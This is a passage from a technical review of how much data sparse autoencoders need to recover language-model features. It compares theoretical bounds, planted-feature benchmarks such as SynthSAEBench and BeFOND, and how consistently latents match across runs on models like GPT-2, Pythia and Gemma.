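The constants reverse this conclusion for small d. For a 10% error, m = 2304 and δ = 1%, the tiles need at least 44 activations for a circle and 1,100 for a sphere, while the subspace guarantee requires 670,000 and 1.5 million. The comparison doesn't prove an advantage for the subspace method on these two shapes at any realistic accuracy. It does at d = 6 and a 1% error, where the subspace guarantee requires 600 million activations and the tiles need at least 710 billion.

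Neither number is a limit set by the data. The theorem assumes noiseless activations that contain only this feature, so they lie exactly in its subspace. Any two activations that aren't parallel determine the plane of a circle, and d linearly independent ones determine a d-dimensional subspace exactly. The exponential requirement therefore can't be a minimax bound and applies only to methods that learn each tile separately.

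Noise makes the comparison more meaningful. Suppose the learner can isolate the activations where the feature is active, apart from noise of variance σ² per coordinate. For large N, the squared error of the principal components, relative to t², is about

((m−d)/N)·(dσ²/t² + d²σ⁴/t⁴)

If each tile instead has to average its own share of the activations, it needs about (m−1)σ²/ε² of them. The table uses t² = 28.8σ², the strength of a feature in the earlier example with an SNR of 1. (The two columns with noise are new estimates, not published theorems.)

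| Feature | Tiles, N_dir·log N_dir | Subspace guarantee | Subspace, no noise | Tiles with noise | Subspace with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (d = 2) | 44 | 670,000 | 2 | 130,000 | 17,000 |
| Sphere (d = 3) | 1,100 | 1.5 million | 3 | 1.6 million | 26,000 |
| d = 6 | 3.7 million | 6.0 million | 6 | 2.3 billion | 58,000 |

All entries are for a 10% error and count only activations where the feature is active. Dividing an entry by the feature's firing rate gives the number of tokens needed.

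When activations are noisy, subspaces have a large advantage because every activation helps to estimate the whole subspace. But a tiled autoencoder may not lose this information permanently. A researcher can cluster the decoder directions and take the cluster's principal components, as Engels and colleagues did. This averages out some of the noise in the individual tiles.

Trained autoencoders also show little sign of exponential splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi count 9 latents for days, 16 for months and 10 for years in the GPT-2 clusters of Engels and colleagues. If days and months are discrete, we would expect 7 latents for days and 12 for months without splitting. They also divide the size of each decoder cluster by the number of principal components that cover 80% of its variance. The median ratio is 2.2 for GPT-2 and 1.7 for Mistral 7B, close to the two latents per axis that Michaud and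 colleagues observed.

### Subspace-aware autoencoders

Dalili and Mahdavi instead divide the autoencoder's latents into groups. Their GPT-2 version has 2,048 groups of six directions each. For each activation, it keeps the ten groups with the largest total response and doesn't penalise individual strengths within a group. A separate penalty discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs. They prove that, for a single feature on a sphere, the best solution puts the whole feature into one group if the group is large enough and the dimension penalty is not too strong. This solution is unique up to the choice of group and a rotation within the subspace.

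The proof doesn't cover several features competing for groups. If two features never fire together, have perpendicular subspaces and can both fit in one group, the loss is the same whether or not they share a group, because the inequality used in the proof becomes an equality for perpendicular subspaces. One learned group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons. Dalili and Mahdavi see it as a consolidation of fragments, but it could equally be several features that happen to share a group.

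Their experiments also don't establish that the grouped autoencoder needs fewer activations. On GPT-2, it explained 98.8% of the variance after 150 million tokens, compared with 99.1% for a standard autoencoder after 300 million. On Mistral 7B, it explained 98.6% after 500 million tokens, compared with 96.7% after a billion. But other researchers had trained the standard autoencoders with their own settings, and the paper doesn't report how those would have performed with half the tokens. When Dalili and Mahdavi trained several designs on the same GPT-2 data, a standard TopK autoencoder explained slightly more variance than the grouped one (99.3% against 98.9%). The grouped one had much less absorption (4.6% against 11.4%), so the experiments are better evidence that grouping reduces absorption than that it reduces the data needed.

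### Dense features and structured residuals

Some features may also be dense, meaning they are active on most or all tokens. A dense feature violates the assumption that codes are sparse and takes up one of the active latents on almost every token.

Gupta and colleagues provide some evidence of dense structure. They took 49,678 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday and replaced the final word of each with each of the other six days. The preceding text shifted all seven positions together within the weekday plane. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, so the shift accounted for about 87% of the scatter's variance. Every excerpt produces some shift, but the experiment doesn't show whether it comes from one dense feature or the sum of many sparse ones.

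A measurement by Dalili and Mahdavi is similarly ambiguous. In GPT-2, a single 256-dimensional subspace captures 74% of the variance of new activations. Up to 16 local subspaces of 16 dimensions each, chosen for each activation from a set of 256, capture 84%. They take the improvement as support for sparse, low-dimensional features. But most of the variance lies in one fixed subspace, as we would expect if much of the activation were dense.

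Curved features also violate the assumption that the noise is independent of the code. If 16 latents cover a circle and only one is active at a time, the reconstruction misses 0.3% of the variance. The angle fully determines this error, but the best linear function of the activation predicts only 0.3% of it. Collecting more activations doesn't reduce the error, but allowing a second active latent can remove it. Bhalla and colleagues found that latents in Llama-3.1-8B approximate manifolds piece by piece, so some of that model's reconstruction error probably has this form.

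It is unclear how much of the activations can't be described as sparse sums of fixed directions. Michaud and colleagues give two possible reasons why autoencoders miss structure: there may be enormous numbers of very rare features, or the autoencoder's assumptions about activations may be wrong. We can't tell which reason applies from the size of the residual. More activations and more latents will help if the missing structure is rare features, but data alone can't fix wrong assumptions.

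### What is left to estimate

A linear model that is only approximately true can leave the directions of many features undetermined. Suppose the model leaves out 1% of the variance, and we accept any dictionary that fits equally well. With 16,384 equally common and strong features, each contributes about 0.006% of the variance. Removing 164 of them changes the fit by only 1%, so this tolerance leaves their directions undetermined. Rare features contribute even less, so they are the first to stop being well defined.

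One replacement for the true dictionary is the dictionary with the lowest population loss. It exists for almost any distribution of activations, and if it is unique, an autoencoder that minimises the loss on its sample approaches it as N grows. However, it depends on the penalty and the number of latents, and it may not be unique. For activations spread evenly around a circle, rotating all the dictionary directions by the same angle doesn't change the loss, so two runs can produce different dictionaries however much data they have.

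Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom explains why autoencoders trained with different seeds disagree. A circle alone can't produce much disagreement by the usual measure. With four or more evenly spaced latents, any two tilings match one to one with cosines of at least 0.707, just above the 0.7 threshold that Paulo and Belrose used. In three dimensions, a rotated set of axes can fail this test, so the explanation works better for features with more dimensions.

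Nelson and colleagues use a definition of identifiability that doesn't require a true dictionary, but agreement between runs depends on the method as well as the data. They describe an autoencoder as covering a curved surface with flat patches, and changing the objective can change the patches.

For features with several dimensions, the subspace is a better target. It doesn't depend on the choice of axes or on how an autoencoder divides it into latents, and the argument from Assouad's lemma should also apply to it. For a strong feature and small tilts, the lower bound would be about a sixteenth of the principal-components error given above.

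The remaining difficulty is deciding which latents belong to the same subspace. Bhalla and colleagues tested several measures on three known manifolds, for colours, days and temperature. The cosine between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used for clustering, failed to separate them. Measures based on whether latents tend to fire together or separately worked much better. They also revealed an unexpected manifold that tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. But these groupings become unreliable when one latent contributes to several manifolds, and there is no bound on how many samples are needed to find the groups.

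## What experiments with planted features show

Theory describes several ways for an autoencoder to miss features, but it can't settle which of them happen in practice. To find out, researchers train autoencoders on artificial activations, as Korznikov and colleagues did, and score the result against the features they planted. They can also run a better method on the same activations. If it finds features that the autoencoder missed, the activations held enough information, so the autoencoder's failure was not a minimax limit. (A method that always returned the planted dictionary would pass without using any data. The experiments below draw the dictionary at random, which rules this out.)

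### How the tests work

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind whose activations have the same dimension and typical length as those of Pythia-160M.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Dimension, m | 768 |
| Features, p | 16,384 random directions, pushed slightly apart |
| Firing rates | from 0.4 down to 0.0005 |
| Active features per activation | 34 on average |
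| Mean strength when active | 5 for the most common features, 4 for the rarest |
| Hierarchy | 10,880 features in 128 trees; a child fires only with its parent, and siblings never fire together |
| Other correlations | weak and random |
| Noise | none |

The absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15 on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about this close together in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

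The benchmark has two main scores. The matched cosine pairs latents with features one to one and averages the absolute cosines of the pairs. Random latents would get no more than about 0.15. F1 measures whether a latent is active on the right activations. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches, and

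F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a control that illustrates why both scores are necessary. The control shuffles a trained autoencoder's decoder directions among its latents. The matched cosine stays the same because the set of directions is unchanged, but F1 falls because a latent may now fire for one feature and point along another.

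Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five autoencoder designs with 4,096 latents on 200 million activations each, and the best F1 was about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained with the true labels on a sample of 2 million activations, reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear readout can detect these features well. They conclude that the bottleneck lies in the autoencoders and their training. But 4,096 latents can't represent all 16,384 features separately, so part of the shortfall may come from too few latents.

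### A natural-gradient method on the same data

In October, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* by giving every method 16,384 latents. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. For each activation, it repeatedly updates the probability that each latent is on. The evidence for a latent is its inner product with the activation, minus whatever overlapping latents already account for. If two features point in similar directions, strong evidence for one therefore reduces the evidence for the other.

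BeFOND also changes how the decoder learns. Let Φ be the decoder, and let Φ* be the decoder that best fits a batch of activations when the latents' activity is held fixed. Ordinary gradient descent moves Φ at the rate

−η(Φ − Φ*)E

where η is the learning rate and E records how often each pair of latents is on together. The diagonal of E contains the firing rates, so a rare latent learns slowly. The natural gradient multiplies this by the inverse of a matching matrix computed from the model's prior expectations. If the two matrices are equal, E cancels and every latent learns at the same rate. With firing rates from 0.4 to 0.0005, the slowest direction under ordinary gradient descent takes at least 800 times as long as the fastest. For Adam, the usual optimiser for autoencoders, a similar calculation with known codes gives a factor of at least 28.

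The table shows the results after about 200 million activations. The rows marked "modified" use retuned sparsity and training recipes designed to keep latents from dying. Each of these rows comes from one run, while the other rows average three runs.

| Method | Matched cosine | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
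| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 149 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 504 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 495 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 367 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.3 |

(JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch. Matryoshka requires the first latents to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next.)

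The plain autoencoders did worst on the rarest quarter of features, but those features had plenty of data. Even a feature with a firing rate of 0.0005 fired about 100,000 times in 200 million activations. In the JumpReLU rows, a different training recipe raised the matched cosine from 0.48 to 0.86 with the same architecture and number of activations. About half of the plain version's latents were dead. If those pointed in random directions, the live ones already had an average matched cosine of about 0.8.

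BeFOND also learned from far fewer activations. In a separate comparison, it reached a matched cosine of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.28 on the rarest quarter after 1,000 updates, or 2 million activations. Versions that used ordinary gradients instead of natural ones were still below both scores after 205 million. Plain BatchTopK finished only slightly higher, at 0.54 and 0.30, after 200 million. By these figures, BeFOND reached a similar, still mediocre level of recovery with about a hundredth of the data. No other method in the table reached BeFOND's final scores within the budget. BeFOND needs more computation, though, and its current implementation takes 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK over the part of training that Vafaii and colleagues timed.

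BeFOND may lead partly because the test suits it. The method treats each latent as on or off, and planted strengths typically vary by only about an eighth around their mean. Vafaii and colleagues also switched off the benchmark's rule that scales a child's strength with its parent's, which makes strengths even more uniform. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made strengths vary much more, F1 fell for every design they tested, but they did not test BeFOND.

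The ranking of the standard designs also depends on width. In the runs by Vafaii and colleagues, Matryoshka had a higher matched cosine than matching pursuit with 4,096 latents (0.76 against 0.71), but with 16,384 latents, plain Matryoshka fell to 0.58 and matching pursuit rose to 0.81. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so it is hard to say which ranking applies to language models.

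### Dictionary or encoder

In March 2026, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues tried to separate errors in the decoder's directions from errors in the encoder (*Stop Probing, Start Coding*). They generated noiseless activations from up to 10,000 features, with strengths between 0 and 1. As an alternative to a trained encoder, they used FISTA, which searches for the best sparse code for each activation separately. They ran it with the true dictionary, with a dictionary learned by alternately updating codes and directions, and with the decoders of trained autoencoders. Their recovery score is the correlation between inferred and true strengths, so it depends on both the dictionary and the inference.

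Another experiment tested new combinations of features. Feature 1 fired only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the out-of-distribution test. The task was to predict whether feature 1's strength was above 0.5.

With the true dictionary, FISTA had a correlation of at least 0.95 in distribution and 0.83 out of distribution, on new combinations of features. It got about 97% of the out-of-distribution predictions right. With a learned dictionary and up to 500 features, it got 92% right, compared with 83% for a linear probe trained on labels. Autoencoder codes gave no consistent advantage over probing the raw activations, and their recovery fell further than FISTA's out of distribution.

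More data did not fix the autoencoders' poor recovery of the planted features. With 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, the correlation for alternating dictionary learning rose from about 0.5 with 100 activations to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK autoencoders levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 activations. JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as the data increased.

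To find what limits recovery, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's decoder, which holds its dictionary, and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Recovery stayed at about 0.15 to 0.4, while alternating dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the sizes where it worked. They conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck.

TopK is an exception at small sizes. With 100 features, its main problem seems to be the encoder. Its decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, and FISTA with that decoder reached a correlation of 0.87 on new combinations. The encoder's correlation levelled off at less than half that in distribution, and only 49% of the latents it activated were correct.

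Replacing the encoder after training also can't measure how much the original encoder harmed the dictionary during training. The decoder learns from the codes it receives, so wrong codes produce wrong directions, and a better encoder added later still has to use them. In an ablation that supports this, Vafaii and colleagues squeezed the benchmark's features into 256 dimensions, where overlap is severe, and trained BeFOND with and without the step in which active latents suppress overlapping ones. The matched cosine was 0.69 with suppression and 0.28 without it. This score depends only on the decoder, so better inference during training improved the dictionary itself.

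### Matched directions that never fire

A high cosine between a latent's decoder direction and a feature doesn't guarantee that the latent responds to that feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) tested this on a small network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions, representing 22 of them and dropping the other 10. Bal trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations and counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine between it and some decoder direction was at least 0.90. Bal then presented each feature alone 500 times, set the matched latent to zero and measured the effect on the network's output.

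| Autoencoder | Recovered by cosine | Of these, never active for their feature |
|---|---|---|
| Good (k = 4) | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| Degraded (k = 13) | 18 of 22 | 3 |

Zeroing a latent that is already zero has no effect, so these five matches are causally inert when the feature is present. Their cosines were between 0.986 and 0.9998. (The abstract gives a much higher figure of 77% for the degraded autoencoder. That is 17 of all 22 matched pairs in an earlier run, most of which did not pass the cosine test.)

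All five cases arose because the network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. One latent lies along the shared axis, and because its strength can't be negative, it fires for only one member of the pair, but the absolute cosine counts it as a match for both. Signed cosines would remove these false matches. The audit checks only the closest latent for each feature, so another latent may still represent the opposite feature.

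Forcing the inert latents to negative values changed the output for the right feature, with little effect on the others. A direction can therefore be useful for steering a network even when the latent's activity doesn't help detect the feature. This problem shows up in F1 scores, and opposite pairs are very unlikely among random directions in 768 dimensions, so the problem probably has little effect on the SynthSAEBench results.

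### Samples used and samples needed

None of these experiments adds noise to the activations, so the per-feature lower bound is zero. The remaining constraints on the number of activations are the coupon-collector requirement, (1/θ) log p, and the count of equations and unknowns, pm/(m−s), which is only a heuristic.

| Experiment | Every feature appears | Enough equations | Activations used |
|---|---|---|---|
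| SynthSAEBench | 19,400 | 17,000 | 200 million |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, 100 features | 46 | 130 | 100 to 100,000 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, 5,000 features | 4,300 | over 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, 10,000 features | 9,200 | over 10,000 | 5,000 |

With 100 features, alternating dictionary learning began to work between 100 and 1,000 activations, about where the count predicts. The autoencoders failed even with up to 800 times as many activations as the count requires, so the minimax limit does not explain their failure.

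The two largest tests had 5,000 and 10,000 features. With 5,000, all the learned dictionaries were poor, with average cosines of about 0.2 to 0.35. However, each feature fired only about 10 times, and the number of activations was slightly below the count. With 10,000, about 67 features would never have fired. Barin-Pacela and colleagues take the poor dictionaries as evidence that dictionary learning doesn't scale, but 5,000 activations may have been too few to learn the dictionary. FISTA succeeded at these sizes when given the true dictionary, which shows only that the codes were recoverable once the dictionary was known. Repeating the test with 100,000 activations would help to separate a shortage of samples from a weakness of the algorithms.

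For SynthSAEBench, we can ask what the per-feature bound would require if someone added noise as strong as the signal, which means σ of about 1 per coordinate. For a feature with a firing rate of 0.0005 and a strength of 4, a cosine of 0.99 would need at least

767 / (16 × 0.02 × 0.0005 × 4²) ≈ 300,000

activations if the codes were known. Least squares with known codes would need 16 times as many, or 4.8 million. Both numbers are far below 200 million. At this noise level the feature would be close to the detection threshold of 3.9σ, so a learner without the codes would need more.

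Crowding also limits what a test can show. In experiments with up to 200 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that FISTA with the true dictionary recovers codes well once m exceeds about 2s·log(p/s). For SynthSAEBench, this threshold is 420 dimensions, well below the actual 768. For the test by Korznikov and colleagues, which had 3,200 features, it is about 200, but the activations had only 100 dimensions. The codes in that test may therefore have been unrecoverable even with the true dictionary. The dictionary directions could still be learnable, so the test remains informative about dictionary recovery, though harsh.

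### What planted data leave out

SynthSAEBench shows that standard autoencoders can fail with ample data when the linear model holds exactly. It can't show that their failures on language models have the same cause, because its rarest features fire once in 2,000 activations. A language-model feature that fires once in ten million tokens would appear about 20 times in 200 million, and with realistic noise that could be too few examples to recover it. BeFOND's equal learning rates stop rare latents from learning slowly, but they wouldn't increase the number of noisy examples.

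Planted activations also lack the repeated topics of running text and the curved features found in some models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how to set the number of features, the correlations or the depth of the hierarchy to match a real model. They also acknowledge that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to plant.

The scores don't transfer to real models either, because computing them requires the true directions. When Bal applied the audit to a published autoencoder for GPT-2, directions estimated from hand-written prompts had to replace the planted features. Even with the cosine requirement lowered to 0.5, only 7 of 83 concepts had a matching latent, and one of those seven latents never fired for its concept. The other 76 concepts may be missing from the autoencoder, or the prompts may have given poor estimates of their directions.

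## What measurements on language models show

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers measure how closely separately trained autoencoders agree. Two latents usually count as a match if the cosine similarity between them is at least 0.7, which is guaranteed when both are within about 23° of the same feature (a cosine of 0.92). If a latent has no match, either at least one run didn't recover the feature to within a cosine of 0.92, or the latent doesn't correspond to any feature.

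A successful match proves much less, because two runs can share a mistake if they minimise the same loss, were trained on the same activations or started from the same weights. All the main comparisons below keep the type of loss fixed, and most also fix either the activations or the starting weights.

### From 5 million to 500 million activations

In October 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reported the most direct test so far of how much data an autoencoder needs. The test covered four designs (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) on one layer each of Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. It compared runs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with a reference run on 500 million.

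Reconstruction was nearly as good with 5 million activations as with 500 million. Reconstruction is scored by how well the model still predicts the next token when its activations are replaced with their reconstructions. A score of 1 means no damage, and 0 means as much damage as setting the activations to zero. BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents and k = 80, scored 0.979 at 5 million activations, 0.985 at 25 million and 0.987 at 500 million. The difference is more noticeable in the remaining damage, which fell by more than a third, from 0.021 to 0.013, but most of that improvement came by 25 million.

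The latents themselves were much further from the reference. The table shows the share that pass Paulo and Belrose's strict test, which requires a latent's encoder and decoder directions to both match the same partner latent.

| Model | Design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
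| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Despite the 2.2%, the small run had moved towards the reference, though it was not yet close. Its decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.45 with their partners, compared with about 0.09 for random directions. For two thirds of the latents, matching by encoder and matching by decoder also gave the same partner.

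The 28.9% figure is hard to judge because every run is compared with a single reference. If two full runs with different seeds agreed on only 40% of their latents, for example, then 50 million activations would be enough to reach most of the agreement expected from a second full run.

The runs also seem to have started from the same weights. The paper prints three example pairs of matched latents, and in two of them both latents have the same index (2782 and 1507). With unrelated starting weights, the chance of a shared index would be less than one in 10,000 for each pair. A shared start makes matching easier, and a latent that never fires in either run could keep its starting direction and count as a perfect match. This might explain part of ReLU's lead. On Pythia-160M at 5 million activations, the two designs differ mainly above the 0.7 threshold, where 23.5% of ReLU latents fall but only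 1.7% of BatchTopK latents. About 6% of latents fall between 0.5 and 0.7 for both. Repeating the count without latents that never fire would test this explanation.

The choice of training activations also matters. The experiments included farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly keeps the activation farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million activations on Gemma-2-2B, the chosen activations were 29% longer than average, and the BatchTopK score fell from 0.979 to 0.951, but automatic explanations of latents were more accurate in 79% of comparisons. Selecting activations so that rare features fire more often could in principle reduce the number needed, but long activations don't necessarily contain rare features.

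### Data or training steps

The paper is inconsistent about whether the small runs also took fewer gradient steps. It reports the same number of steps for every budget, but it also reports batches of 2,048 activations with each activation used once. That would give about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and 244,000 for 500 million.

In the ReLU autoencoders, the sparsity penalty increases over the first 5,000 steps. If the increase is linear, a run of 2,400 steps would end with the penalty at about half strength. Among the reference runs with 16,384 latents, halving the penalty from 0.06 to 0.03 raised the number of active latents per token from 84 to 271. But the 5-million run with a penalty of 0.06 ended with 83, as if the penalty had reached full strength. So either the run took more than 2,400 steps or the penalty increased over fewer steps than stated. To take all 244,000 steps,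 the run would have needed to use batches of about 20 activations or reuse each activation about a hundred times.

Either way, something other than the number of activations changed between budgets, so the rise from 2.2% to 28.9% is best read as the combined effect of more data and more training.

*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov) separates the number of distinct activations from the total number seen in training by replaying a stored set. It finds that quality depends mainly on the number of distinct activations, and that adding more brings little benefit beyond a fairly small number. Past that point, replaying the same set preserves both reconstruction and interpretability, on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models and with three autoencoder designs. A run that sees each activation only once may therefore do worse than its data would allow. However, reconstruction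 and interpretability do not measure whether another run would learn the same latents.

### Different seeds, same activations

Paulo and Belrose tested the opposite case, using runs with different starting weights but the same activations in the same order, so differences in the data can't cause disagreement between them. A small sample could still contribute to disagreement by leaving the loss so flat in some directions that the starting weights decide the outcome. The test also can't detect sampling errors that both runs share.

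The 42% agreement on Pythia-160M came after training on 8 billion tokens, 16 times the largest budget above. Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as more runs were added, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. Longer training increased agreement, while more latents or a larger k reduced it.

Rare latents were the least likely to match, and the most frequent ones appeared in all nine runs. But many unmatched latents fired more often than latents found in every run, so rarity can't be the only cause. Unmatched latents can also be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, yet its cosine similarity with the latent paired with it in the other run was 0.10. If a model has more features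 than the autoencoder has latents, each run may find a different selection of real features.

### Unstable latents and their subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues scaled this up to 96 TopK autoencoders, each trained on GPT-2 with a billion tokens, again in the same order. For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder direction within the 0.7 threshold. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it does so in at most 5%.

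The proportions depend heavily on the design, even with the same language model, layer and number of latents:

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

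An L1 penalty almost eliminates unstable latents. This doesn't prove that its latents are more accurate, since the penalty may lead every run to the same solution among several that fit equally well.

Unstable latents matter little for reconstruction. Removing four times as many of them as stable ones, to allow for their lower firing rates, still harmed it much less. Unstable latents also tend to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, although many latents still received convincing descriptions. Agreement between runs therefore reflects something the language model has learned, whereas a convincing automatic description may not.

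The paper's main explanation is that unstable latents lie in a subspace that every run finds but divides up differently. The principal directions of one run's unstable latents describe those of another run almost as well as their own. But the subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 500 out of 768, compared with 620 for stable latents. A random 500-dimensional subspace would contain about 65% of the squared length of an unrelated direction, so much of the overlap is expected by chance.

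Their synthetic test is much cleaner, but it points to a different cause. They planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, with the last 20 confined to a single plane. Across seeds, the autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that such features may be identifiable only as a subspace. Yet they recovered some of the directions by taking activations in which a single unstable latent was active, subtracting the contributions of the other latents and clustering what remained. The cluster centres were much closer to the planted features, so the activations did contain information about these directions that the autoencoder hadn't captured. When they fixed the improved directions in the decoder and retrained the encoder, explained variance didn't improve, so the loss didn't favour them.

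More training doesn't eliminate the unstable latents either. As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the number of steps grew in proportion, their share dropped and then levelled off at about 8%.

### An autoencoder built to be stable

Nelson and colleagues tried to improve agreement by changing the autoencoder. They first allowed strengths to be negative, then added a penalty that pushes latents active on the same token towards being perpendicular, and finally replaced the encoder with one that refines its code five times. The table compares runs with different seeds on planted features and on Pythia-160M. "Overlap" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

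| Version | Planted: cosine | Planted: overlap | Pythia: cosine | Pythia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With penalty and better encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On planted features, the full version is almost perfectly reproducible. On Pythia-160M, its features overlap slightly less between runs than those of ordinary TopK, although it has the lowest reconstruction error of the four methods. The gain there comes from allowing negative strengths. Adding the penalty then lowers the overlap on Pythia-160M but raises it from 0.52 to 0.59 on the vision model DINOv2.

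Nelson and colleagues take the low error and poor agreement together as a sign that the remaining problem is optimisation. That is plausible, but the planted features were also an easy case, because they had no noise, were all equally common and obeyed the linear model exactly. The full version learned them from about 80 million activations, while the Pythia runs used 512 million. If Pythia's activations aren't sparse sums of fixed directions, a more flexible encoder could fit them well in several different ways, and agreement would fall even if optimisation succeeded.

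### Features that persist across sizes and data

Peng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. Their recovery principle predicts that a small autoencoder finds the most common features and that larger ones keep them. They tested this on embeddings from a model in Google's Gemini family and a model based on Llama. An embedding is a single vector for a whole text, so their 90 million inputs are less repetitive than activations from neighbouring tokens.

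The autoencoders had 512 to 131,072 latents. Of the directions found with 4,096 latents, 73% for the Gemini model and 69% for the other model had a match at every larger size. Matching latents by when they are active, instead of by direction, gave 60% and 66%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the principle predicts.

They then trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia datasets and one without them. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across collections. Usually about 1% of principal components matched, and never more than 15%. This is the only comparison here that deliberately changes the kind of text, so the matches are unlikely to be artefacts of one sample. Principal components are a weak baseline, though, because by definition they depend on the variances in the data. Comparing two runs on the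 same collection with different seeds would show how much of the disagreement comes from the change of text.

A third test involved general and specific features, such as words that start with "a" and words that start with "ab". With 512 latents, the "a" latent was active on 96% of "ab" words. With 2,048 latents this fell to 24%, because a separate "ab" latent was active instead, and at still larger sizes the share rose again. The dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders were allowed as many active latents as the largest ones, so in this case too low a limit on active latents caused the splitting.

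These results conflict less with the seed experiments than they appear to. An autoencoder with 4,096 latents has room mainly for common features, whereas the one Paulo and Belrose trained on Llama 3 8B had 131,072 latents and many more rare features. The test that gave the 70% match rate is also more lenient, because it compares decoder directions without requiring the encoder directions to match too. Embeddings may also behave differently from token activations. Both groups find that common features tend to be reproducible. A 70% match rate for a small dictionary does not establish what share of a large one is reliable.

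### Weighing the explanations

**Too few activations.** This can't explain the 2.2% by itself. In the earlier example with an SNR of 1, the lower bound for an average feature was 51,000 activations, about a hundredth of the smallest budget, and that was for a cosine of 0.99. We can also ask how many firings a cosine of 0.7 would take. With known codes and 80 active features, averaging over n firings gives a cosine of about

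1/√(1 + 80/n)

which reaches 0.7 at n = 77. In 5 million activations, any feature that fires more than once in 65,000 tokens fires that often. For rarity to account for the failures, 98% of the latents would have to be rarer than this. The other 360 or so would then have to supply nearly all of the 80 active latents on every token, so each would fire on more than a fifth of all tokens. Requiring ten times as many firings barely changes this result. In GPT-2, even the unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, or 1.8 million times in a billion.

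Rare features could still contribute if one latent covers several of them. An unstable latent in GPT-2 was described as "words starting with 'Rum', 'mist', and 'of'". Such a latent can fire often even though each feature it covers is rare. The immediate problem is then too few latents, which more activations alone wouldn't fix.

Some features may be unstable because the distribution of activations doesn't determine their directions. This would be equally true at 5 million activations and at 500 million, so it can't explain the rise in matches, but it could explain some of the 8% that remain unstable at 10 billion. The reproducible subspaces are weak evidence for this explanation, because the synthetic test shows that the same pattern can arise when the activations do contain the directions.

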